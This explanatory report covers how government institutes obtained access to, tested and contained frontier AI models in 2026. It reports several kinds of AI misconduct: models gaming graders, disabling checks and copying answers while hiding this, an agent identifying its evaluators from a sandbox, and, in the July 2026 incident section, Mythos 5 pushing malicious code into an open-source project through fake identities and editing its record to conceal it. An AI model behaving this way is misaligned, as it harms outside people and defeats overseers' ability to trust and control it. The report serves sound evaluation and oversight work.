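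A developer can also sell different versions at the same time. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with two sets of safeguards, and the looser set is for vetted users. Measurements of the model's underlying hacking ability apply to both versions, but refusal rates apply only to the version the evaluators used.

The same caution applies to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Both models broke into a well-defended practice network in every completed run, but UK AISI tested them with their cyber safeguards disabled. A customer using the public versions might not get the same help.

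A developer should identify the exact version it supplies and give notice of every later change to the training, safeguards, system prompt or tools. Evaluators could then repeat only the tests that the change might affect. Without notice, they would have to repeat every test or assume that nothing important had changed.

### The January 2026 proposal

Developers that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, commit to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access to make this vague term more concrete.

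| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, including versions without safeguards, and written reasoning | Outline of training data, deployment and internal results; more detail on safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates or low-risk models |
| AL2 | Adds output probabilities, further training and classifier responses | Adds technical settings and detailed test methods | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in ability |
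| AL3 | Adds full access to internal workings and classifiers | Adds full internal reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Very large jumps, or release decisions that depend on the results |

They based the levels on companies' published evaluation reports, existing standards for evaluators, research on access, and consultations with experts. They make a good case that deeper access can reveal more, but because they did not run an experiment comparing a team given AL1 with one given AL3, they can't say how many more dangerous abilities a government would find by demanding deeper access.

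The evidence for white-box access comes mainly from open models, whose weights anyone can download. In studies of these models, researchers who could alter a model's internal state found harmful behaviour that ordinary queries had missed. Charnock and colleagues found no case of outside evaluators trying such methods on a closed frontier model. The methods would probably work on closed models too, but evaluators might need months to adapt their tools to a new company's systems.

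The evaluation time they propose is ambitious even at AL1, the lowest level. They present AL1 as current best practice, and it includes at least 20 business days, the period that the EU code treats as appropriate for most evaluations. Yet they report that UK AISI and another evaluator, Apollo Research, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. They acknowledge that they had only public information about access, so some evaluators may have had better terms than those reported.

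Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies. That seems right for most of its parts, since developers have already offered output probabilities, further training and classifier responses in one setting or another. Offering all of them together, for a month before release, would be new.

### Theft, trade secrets and delay

Developers have good reasons to be careful about what they hand over. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the company's classifiers and train away its refusals. More limited access can also leak information. Researchers have used output probabilities to work out details of a closed model's size and design, and a list of known weaknesses in the safeguards would help an attacker.

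The companies' own servers may not be safe either. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, told The Guardian that AI companies could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). This strengthens the case for keeping copies to a minimum, because a thief could target each new copy. It is a weaker argument against letting evaluators query a version without safeguards that is hosted on the developer's servers.

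For that kind of work, a developer can provide accounts that expire automatically, limit each evaluator to the tools the job requires, and log what everyone does. It can let evaluators read the most sensitive documents in a room on its premises. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer that keep each side's data hidden from the other, might eventually allow deeper tests without exposing the weights or the government's questions. They are still hard to use for computations as large as a frontier model requires.

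Trade secrets are harder to protect by technical means, because evaluators remember what they learn. Someone who tests models for several companies could unintentionally carry an idea from one to another. The usual protection is a non-disclosure agreement, which can also specify what an evaluator may publish.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows both the benefits and the drawbacks of such terms. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, but METR could disclose any removal and whether its findings depended heavily on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR still published its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders could not check much of the reasoning behind them.

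The third objection is delay. A long evaluation takes up the developer's engineering time and may hold back a product while competitors release theirs. A permanent contact person and standard terms would reduce the time both sides spend on arrangements. Deeper access can shorten testing, since evaluators who can see output probabilities need fewer attempts to get a precise result. Evaluators can also start on an early version, as long as they get enough time with the final one to check what has changed.

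### What American developers have agreed to provide

The 2024 US agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI provided for joint safety research as well as testing. The public descriptions of the agreements don't set out levels of access like those above.

The terms NIST announced in May 2026 for Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI are only a little more specific. They allow for joint research, information sharing and voluntary product improvements. Specialists from other agencies give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

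NIST says developers "frequently" supply models with weakened safeguards, but that doesn't mean the agreements require it. The announcement doesn't mention a minimum testing period, or whether testers can see output probabilities, train the model further or access its weights. It also doesn't say whether a developer must report late changes to a model. The public can't tell whether the agreements contain such terms.

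Anthropic made its own commitments on June 30, 2026, the day the government lifted its export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company promised four things:

- It would give government partners expanded early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. They would also get the safeguards, and Anthropic's technical staff would work beside them during the tests.
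- It would tell the government promptly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share new safeguards for independent testing.
- It would set up teams for joint research and provide a significant amount of computing power for government testing.
- It would work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the industry.

The promise to share new safeguards helps most with the problem of changing versions. CAISI had just tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic modified them, so the company was offering to do regularly what it had already done under pressure. The first promise is more open to interpretation, because Anthropic did not specify how early access would come, how long it would last or who would decide whether a model "materially" advanced the frontier. It also made no promise about output probabilities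 or the weights.

### Thirty days, or one week

Executive Order 14409 sets a maximum of 30 days, which contain 20 to 22 weekdays. That is about as long as the 20 business days that the EU code sets as a minimum.

A team testing one model for cyber and biological risks might divide the time as follows, starting on a Monday. The stages overlap because different people do them.

| Stage | With 30 days | With one week |
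|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Days 1–4 | Day 1 |
| Main runs | Days 4–14 | Days 2–4 |
| Expert marking | Days 8–19 | Days 3–4 |
| Retests | Days 18–25 | None |
| Writing and checking | Days 22–30 | Days 5–7 |

During set-up, engineers connect the model to the agent software and the practice networks. They confirm which version they have and run a few familiar tasks, since a strange score at this point usually means a technical fault. The main runs can continue overnight and through the weekend, and the team can run many at once if the developer's service allows it.

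Expert marking is harder to speed up. Suppose the biology tests produce 200 long answers, and two experts each spend half an hour on every one:

200 × 2 × 0.5 hours = 200 hours

Four experts who each mark for six hours a day would need just over eight working days to mark every answer twice. The one-week plan allows two days, which gives them 48 hours of marking between them. They could mark 96 answers once, but would have to drop more than half of the answers and the second opinion. Or they could mark 48 answers twice and drop about three-quarters of the answers.

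The short plan includes no retests, so the team can't find out whether a surprising failure came from the model or from a broken tool, give an agent more tokens on the tasks it nearly finished, or check whether the developer's fix works. The team would probably also have to drop further training and any test it had to design for this particular model. Charnock and colleagues expect similar losses even with three weeks.

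SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra fell between the two plans. SecureBio got access on October 26 and delivered preliminary findings on October 30. It received new versions on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before OpenAI released the model. METR had 10 business days of access to Mythos 5.1 and the same for Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). It described both assessments as preliminary.

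The SecureBio case suggests that five working days can be enough to find a glaring fault, at least for a team with its tests ready. But if SecureBio's access had ended on that first Friday, it could not have confirmed that the updated version refused the requests. A short test is also poor evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because the evaluators may not have had time to bring it out.

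### How UK AISI lost access in September 2026

American companies that supply UK AISI with models also have to consider what their own government wants. In early September, Anthropic did not give the institute its new Mythos 5.1 model. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that this was the first time UK AISI had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Anthropic wrote that only certain American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to expand access.

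A likely reason emerged on September 24, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior administration official told Politico that the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model.

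The companies' responses are only partly known. Anthropic appeared to have complied, at least with Mythos 5.1, but declined to comment to Politico. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Two days before the report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that UK AISI would not get to test these models, but neither company had confirmed this.

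OpenAI had shared another model, GPT-6 Astra, with UK AISI shortly before. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated September 3, includes UK AISI's evaluations of the model's alignment and of how easily people could monitor it. UK AISI therefore hadn't lost access to every new American model that month. This doesn't necessarily contradict the official's account of the policy, since American agencies may have tested GPT-6 Astra first.

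American agencies could reasonably test first, since fewer people would have access to an unreleased model and the US government could fix weaknesses in its own systems before a powerful hacking tool spread. But if the US review took 30 days and UK AISI then needed 20 business days, testing would take about 58 days, and many developers would release the model before the British tests were finished. Both governments could instead test at the same time, as they did with OpenAI's o1 in 2024.

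The White House seems to have dropped the request within weeks. The Telegraph reported the reversal on October 11, and Reuters relayed it in a story carried by The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. Butcher, also summarising the Telegraph's report, wrote that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change and that it restored access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

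UK AISI has since published results for a newer American model. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), released on December 1, covers tests of versions with their cyber safeguards disabled. OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks earlier, so early access is plausible, but UK AISI did not state when it received the model. It expects to test other companies' models in future.

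As of early December, UK AISI has probably regained most of the access it lost. But that access is no more secure than before. The White House restricted it with an informal request and apparently restored it just as informally, so another request could restrict it again.

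## How is a model tested, from the question to the result?

Once evaluators have access to a model, they need to turn broad worries into something they can measure. One such worry is that the model will help criminals break into companies. UK AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, shows how evaluators do this for hacking.

### From a threat to a set of tasks

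Evaluators start by describing the threat: who the attacker is, what they want to reach and how much of the work the model has to do. "Can this model hack?" is too vague to test. Evaluators can instead ask whether the model could take over a small company's network without human help, once someone has given it a way in. This version specifies where the model should start and what counts as success.

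UK AISI used two kinds of task in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In capture-the-flag challenges, each of which tests a specific skill, the model has to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden string of characters called the flag. In cyber ranges, which are practice networks, the model has to link many steps together. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from a first look around the network to full control of it. UK AISI and CAISI (2026), who used the range again in July, described it as covering about 20 machines in four separate parts of a network.

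The short challenges are easy to repeat and show which skills a model lacks. The ranges are closer to a real attack, but a failure can be hard to interpret. Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a range about attacking operational technology (the computers that control industrial equipment). It got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems, so the test revealed little about its ability to attack industrial ones.

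### Something to compare the score with

A human baseline compares a model's score with what people can do. UK AISI estimates that an expert would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. In UK AISI's later test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to work out how a program functions internally, a task that could take an expert about 12 hours, Digital Today reported. Such figures are rough because experts differ a good deal in speed and an estimate isn't the same as a timed trial.

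Evaluators also compare the new model with older ones on the same tasks. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. This comparison is more precise than one with humans because evaluators can give both models the same network, tools and budget, but it can't show whether the older model was already too dangerous.

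Older-model baselines also go out of date quickly. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. AISI revised the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend too.

### Getting the model's best effort

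A test that gives a capable model poor tools will understate what the model can do. UK AISI therefore explicitly told Mythos Preview to attack, gave it network access and let it use up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the ranges. The model was still improving as it approached that limit, so its score is better read as a minimum.

Another UK AISI cyber exercise covered seven models and 122 runs. UK AISI switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and left the models with access to the open internet, because a capable human attacker would have that access too.

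Weak elicitation is hard to notice, since a badly equipped model and an incapable one both fail. One check is to vary the agent software, the prompt or the budget and see whether the score changes. UK AISI published a structured protocol for such experiments in July 2025. Another check is to repeat a test for which the developer has published a score. If the evaluators' score is much lower, they have probably set something up wrongly. Both checks are good at catching mistakes, but they can't rule out that someone with more time or a better idea would get better performance from the model.

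### Repeated attempts, and what "we found nothing" means

A model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, because it generates its output partly at random. UK AISI ran Mythos Preview five times on each challenge and ten times on The Last Ones. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones.

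Other models soon finished the range too. GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Today. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). Kimi K3, the Chinese model that the British and American institutes tested together, finished it once.

With ten attempts, the measured success rate can differ a lot from the true rate by chance. The 95% intervals in the table show the range of true success rates consistent with each result. They use the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) method.

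| Model | Complete attacks in 10 attempts | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 3% to 56% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 | 26% to 88% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | 0.3% to 45% |

These results are too uncertain for a ranking. If the two versions of Mythos Preview had the same true success rate and finished the range nine times between them, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes about 37% of the time. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, which is better evidence of progress.

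A result of zero is even easier to misread. Suppose a model fails all 20 attempts at a task. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)^20. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

An evaluator who writes "we found nothing" after 20 attempts has ruled out a high success rate, but the model could still succeed about 14% of the time (roughly one attempt in seven), which is a high enough rate to be useful.

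An attacker can manage with much less than 14%. If a model succeeds 5% of the time and the attacker makes 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

A test of 20 attempts on the same model, which has a 5% chance of success per attempt, would record no successes about 36% of the time, since 0.95^20 ≈ 0.36. The test would then have missed a capability that would very probably work for a criminal who kept trying.

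The 92% figure is correct only if the attempts are independent. If the model always fails at the same step because it lacks a skill, another 49 attempts won't help. Defenders may also notice the first break-in and close the gap. But a criminal who doesn't care which company to rob can try 50 different ones and change the instructions each time, so the calculation is fairly realistic for untargeted crime.

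Evaluators can lower the upper bound by running more attempts. They need 59 failures in a row to bring it down to 5%, and 299 for 1%. At the highest price in UK AISI's March study, 299 attempts of 100 million tokens each would cost about $36,000 per task. Few agencies will do this for every task, so a report of no successes should at least give the number of attempts, the budget and the upper bound.

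A related weakness of average scores is that they don't show whether a model fails the same tasks every time. A model that scores 50% might solve half the tasks on every attempt and never solve the others, or it might solve every task on half its attempts. The second model is much more useful to an attacker who can retry, so evaluators should also report how many tasks a model solved at least once.

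### Marking and reading the transcripts

Cyber tasks are easy to mark automatically. Software can check whether the model submitted the right flag and record which steps of a range it has completed.

Evaluators then read the transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote and did. They may find that the model failed because it refused the task, a tool was broken or nobody could have broken into the network, or that it succeeded by taking a shortcut. UK AISI manually reviews transcripts for all the capability evaluations it publishes. This takes a lot of time when an agent has worked through tens of millions of tokens, so the institute has also built software to help reviewers follow an agent's work and choose what to read closely.

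### Writing the conclusion

UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once it had access to them. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, because the test ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms.

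This is a sensible way to state confidence, because the institute was sure of the ability it had seen and unsure about conditions it had not tested. A fuller version would add that the model finished the range in three of ten attempts, with an interval of 7% to 65%, and that more tokens would probably have raised the rate. The institute also said it would test models on ranges with defences, and later did so with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy.

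### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month gap

CAISI (2026) had a different purpose when it tested V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in April. It wanted to compare the model with American ones, and it concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier.

CAISI used nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a common scoring method. They covered cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI chose all nine in advance, so it could not pick the ones that produced a convenient answer. It ran the model on rented graphics processors with the settings DeepSeek recommended. To check for errors in the set-up, it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of science questions. This check gives less assurance about the software that let the model act as an agent, because GPQA-Diamond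 only asks questions.

To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A statistical program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores. CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each give or take 28. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that DeepSeek's model had a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

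The scale uses one number to describe a model's ability, which is questionable here because DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on one mathematics benchmark and 32% on the hacking one. The hacking score is more relevant to an official concerned about cyberattacks, but it is less reliable than it appears because CAISI estimated it from a subset of the 285 challenges. CAISI also limited each hacking attempt to 1 million tokens, weighted by type, and all the models might have scored higher with a higher limit.

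### How biology and safeguard tests differ

Evaluators can let a model attack a practice network, but they can't let volunteers grow a dangerous pathogen to test the model's advice, so they have to use a less direct measure. According to Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking*, UK AISI asked five models more than 600 private questions about biology and chemistry in 2024. Human experts answered the same questions, with access to web search and up to an hour. Three of the models did about as well as the experts.

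A high score on such questions does not establish uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with existing tools. If a novice could find the same answers in a textbook, the model adds little. To measure uplift, evaluators can randomly split volunteers into two groups, give only one group the model, and set both the same harmless task.

These studies need many people. Suppose 12 of 40 volunteers succeed with the model and 6 of 40 succeed without it. The success rate doubles from 15% to 30%, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +33 percentage points, so the model might have doubled the volunteers' chances or made no difference.

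In a test of safeguards, the evaluator acts as an attacker and tries to make the model give harmful help. The average refusal rate matters less here, because someone who finds a universal jailbreak can use it repeatedly. A model that refuses 999 of 1,000 harmful requests may still be unsafe if attackers can learn from the one it answered how to rewrite the others.

If evaluators find no jailbreak, the weight of that result depends on how hard they looked. They should report how many hours they spent, how skilled they were and what they knew about the safeguards. A failed manual search is less reassuring now that attacks can be automated. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

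Safeguards on open-weight models need a further test, because users can change the model. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, appeared potentially more resistant to jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models. It also better resisted agent hijacking, in which hidden instructions, for example in an email, take control of an AI agent. But CAISI tested only jailbreaks that use prompts, and people who run the model on their own computers can get around its safeguards in other ways. In October, UK AISI studied protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data, and found a similar problem. The filtering worked, but further training could potentially undo it.

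### Models that cheat

An agent can pass a task without having the ability the task is meant to measure. In late 2025, CAISI searched its old test records for such cases. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* divides them into solution contamination, where the model gets hold of the answer, and grader gaming, where it satisfies the automatic grading without doing the task.

CAISI gives examples of both. GPT-5 found online walkthroughs of old hacking challenges and copied the flag from one of them. GPT-4o was supposed to make a server hang by exploiting a particular flaw. Instead, it sent the server endless random data until the server stopped responding, and the marking software recorded a success.

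| Benchmark | Type of cheating | Runs solved by cheating, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | Finding flags or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | Looking up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabling checks to pass the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version | Crashing the server by another route | 4.8% |

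Most of these rates are too low to change an average score much, but the 4.8% rate on CVE-Bench could nearly double the score of a weak model that honestly solved 5% of the tasks. The cheating was also concentrated in a few of the 15 tasks, where several models found the same loophole. The rates come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to how often current models succeed in cheating.

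UK AISI counted attempts to cheat as well as successes. It reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) that every model it checked tried to cheat in some of its cyber tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* put the number of models at five and the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1% of runs. More capable models did not cheat more often, which suggests that how a developer trains a model affects cheating more than the model's ability does.

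Asking models whether they cheated doesn't work well as a check, because they did not reliably admit it and described cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

Evaluators do better by closing loopholes and reading transcripts, and CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes both. CAISI now runs coding tests offline, and in cyber tests it allows only software installation and access to approved websites. It also rewrote vague instructions. On CVE-Bench, for example, it now tells models that they must exploit the specified flaw and that crashing the server another way counts as a failure.

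CAISI searches the transcripts by having several AI models flag suspicious runs, which people then check. The models became more reliable reviewers once CAISI gave them the intended solution to each task. UK AISI also combines an AI monitor with manual review, and it believes that no undetected cheating has inflated its published results. That is hard to prove, because evaluators can estimate how much a monitor misses only by testing it on cheating that a person has already recognised, and both the monitor and the people might miss a new kind of cheating.

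Restricting internet access can also make a model seem less dangerous than it is, because real attackers look things up. CAISI's restrictions make comparisons between models fairer, while UK AISI's open internet access gives a better idea of the worst a model could do. An agency deciding about a release probably needs both kinds of test.

In a cyber test, cheating can itself be a finding. If a model crashes a server by an unplanned route, evaluators should mark the attempt as a failure but record the attack separately, because the model still crashed a server.

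### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises that it is being tested may behave better than usual or do badly on purpose. The clues can be as simple as a computer name or a task that looks too tidy.

In April 2026, UK AISI reported what an AI agent could learn about its surroundings. It put the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate an agent from other systems. Despite the institute's first countermeasures, the agent identified UK AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. This shows that an agent can find out where it is, though not that it would change its behaviour as a result.

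A model's ability to recognize a test is a bigger problem for some tests than for others. A model that recognizes a hacking exercise may still perform as well as it can, and then its score is valid. But a test of whether a model follows the rules when nobody seems to be watching loses much of its value once the model identifies the situation as a possible test.

Evaluators can remove obvious clues that a model is being tested, look for mentions of testing in its reasoning, and compare its behaviour in realistic and artificial settings. They can also train the model further to see whether it has hidden abilities. None of these checks is very reliable. The OpenClaw agent found clues that the institute had missed, and a model's reasoning, which often doesn't show that it is cheating, may not show that it suspects a test either. UK AISI compared ten methods for detecting deliberate underperformance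 in December 2025. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, has since urged NIST to support better methods for dealing with models that recognise tests.

### Tasks the model has seen before

If the test questions were in a model's training data, the model may reproduce memorized answers. Blocking its internet access doesn't prevent this, because the information is already in the model.

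Evaluators' main check is to test the model on private tasks. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro included two benchmarks with restricted tasks. In DeepSeek's own results, the model performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. CAISI found its performance closer to that of GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

| Benchmark | Who could see the tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
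|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Challenges from a university's training platform | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | A few outside organisations | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (translating software between programming languages) | CAISI | 44% | 60% | 78% |

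DeepSeek's model nearly matches Opus 4.6 on the public benchmarks but falls well behind on the restricted ones. Leaked tasks would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove a leak. The science questions are now so easy for these models that the scores barely distinguish them. The hacking benchmark shows a similar gap, although its challenges came from an existing platform. DeepSeek may also have reported the tests on which its model did best.

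Private tasks work well until somebody sees them. CAISI could run DeepSeek's model without sending PortBench to the company. With a closed model, evaluators usually have to trust the developer not to keep the questions. NIST is also building its supply of unseen material. In July 2026 it launched the AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models in selected areas on data that only NIST provides, according to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026).

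However, outsiders can't check a private test for mistakes. CAISI suggests that evaluators share a representative part of their data and keep the rest private, which would let others look for mistakes without exposing the whole test.

### NIST's guidance on evaluation

NIST's guidance for evaluators is voluntary, and several of the main documents came out as drafts. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced one of these drafts, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, analysing the results and reporting them. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff at organisations that test AI systems. It applies to tests like CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, but not to studies with human volunteers.

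NIST's AI 800-3, which deals with statistics, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on similar questions in general, ExecutiveGov reported. Kimi K3's result on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser, shows why this distinction matters. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution (making the target run any program the attacker chooses), while the best models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

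Kimi K3 still scored 32% overall because the benchmark also measures partial progress towards an attack, but it did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of those 41 flaws. If the flaws were a random sample of similar ones, its true success rate could be as high as 7%, by the same calculation as before. Since all 41 are in one piece of software, the result is little evidence of how the model would perform on flaws in other software, such as an email server.

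NIST's newest draft, SP 2400-801, concerns uplift. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for super intelligence, announced the draft on November 24 and invited comments until February 22, 2027. In August, NIST also published a draft on how organisations can design their own tests. That draft sets out a four-stage method, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

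This guidance should make results easier to compare and repeat, but officials can't use it to decide how high a score is too high. The public doesn't know whether the NSA follows any of it in the classified cyber tests.

### When several teams test the same model

National institutes have worked on common methods through a group now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. A joint exercise in July 2025 dealt with agents and covered risks including leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber threats. In December 2025, CAISI hosted members and industry representatives in San Diego, where a preliminary consensus on automated tests emerged, according to CAISI (2026). The network met again in Seoul in July 2026. These exchanges have mostly been about how to test models, and much less about the dangers of a particular model.

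In the joint British and American test, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Because of how the developer hosted the model, the institutes could run only some of their tests, and they based its overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone. They gave that score a wider margin of error than the others. The institutes published a single set of results, so outsiders can't tell whether separate teams would have reached the same numbers.

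DeepSeek V4 Pro allows a rough comparison of that kind. CAISI estimated that it was eight months behind the frontier. In UK AISI's cyber tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because CAISI combined five subjects and UK AISI looked only at hacking. An official worried about cyberattacks should probably give more weight to UK AISI's estimate.

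Teams can get different results even when they use the same benchmark. While investigating cheating, CAISI discovered that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access and other evaluators had not. It learned this only by reading transcripts that the others had published. CAISI's scores on that benchmark also tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, agent software and token budgets. Institutes that want to check each other's work therefore need to agree on these settings first, or they may mistake a difference in set-up for a disagreement about the model.

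## How do evaluators keep a dangerous test from doing harm?

Evaluators create a capable attacker when they weaken a model's safeguards and give it open internet access and a large token budget. The model also has hacking tools, a target and a reason to keep trying.

UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that the evaluators' software runs the agent's commands in a sandbox, which should contain the test. But if an engineer gets one network setting wrong, a command meant for a practice machine can reach a real company's computer. The agent may not treat that company any differently from a practice target, because the evaluators may have told it that everything it encounters is part of an exercise.

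A mistake in a dangerous test can hurt someone who never agreed to take part. Most other testing mistakes produce a wrong score, and evaluators can repeat the run.

### UK AISI's incident of July 2026

The UK AISI exercise with seven models and 122 runs went wrong in July 2026. It was a routine comparison of an existing cyber range with a new one, and each agent had a challenge to solve. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, staff deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and did not expect them to use it against real people.

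In the most serious case between July 25 and 28, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers, who approve changes, to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent files and messages to real people. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

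| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about 21% of its runs, but this is an unreliable estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because some agents built on what others had left, and most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. The other five models took no unsanctioned actions, but that is weak evidence too, because each had only about nine runs. A model that took such actions in 21% of its runs would still have about a 12% chance of taking none in nine runs.

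On the morning of July 28, the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network, which hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. But nobody had been watching the evaluation as it ran, so the activity had gone on for up to three days.

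UK AISI found no real-world harm, though it admitted that several cases came close to causing it. People outside the institute prevented the worst outcomes. A human maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in an isolated environment.

The institute gave several causes. In some runs, a faulty prompt made it seem that the agent could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. The faulty prompt can't explain all the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because that had not seemed necessary with earlier models. The institute had also judged open internet access an acceptable risk for those earlier models and did not revisit the decision soon enough.

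Other evaluators can probably learn the most from that old decision. Three weeks before the incident, UK AISI had published an account of an exercise in which its engineers used frontier models to search its research platform for misconfigurations. Such a search can find mistaken settings but is much less likely to flag one that someone chose deliberately.

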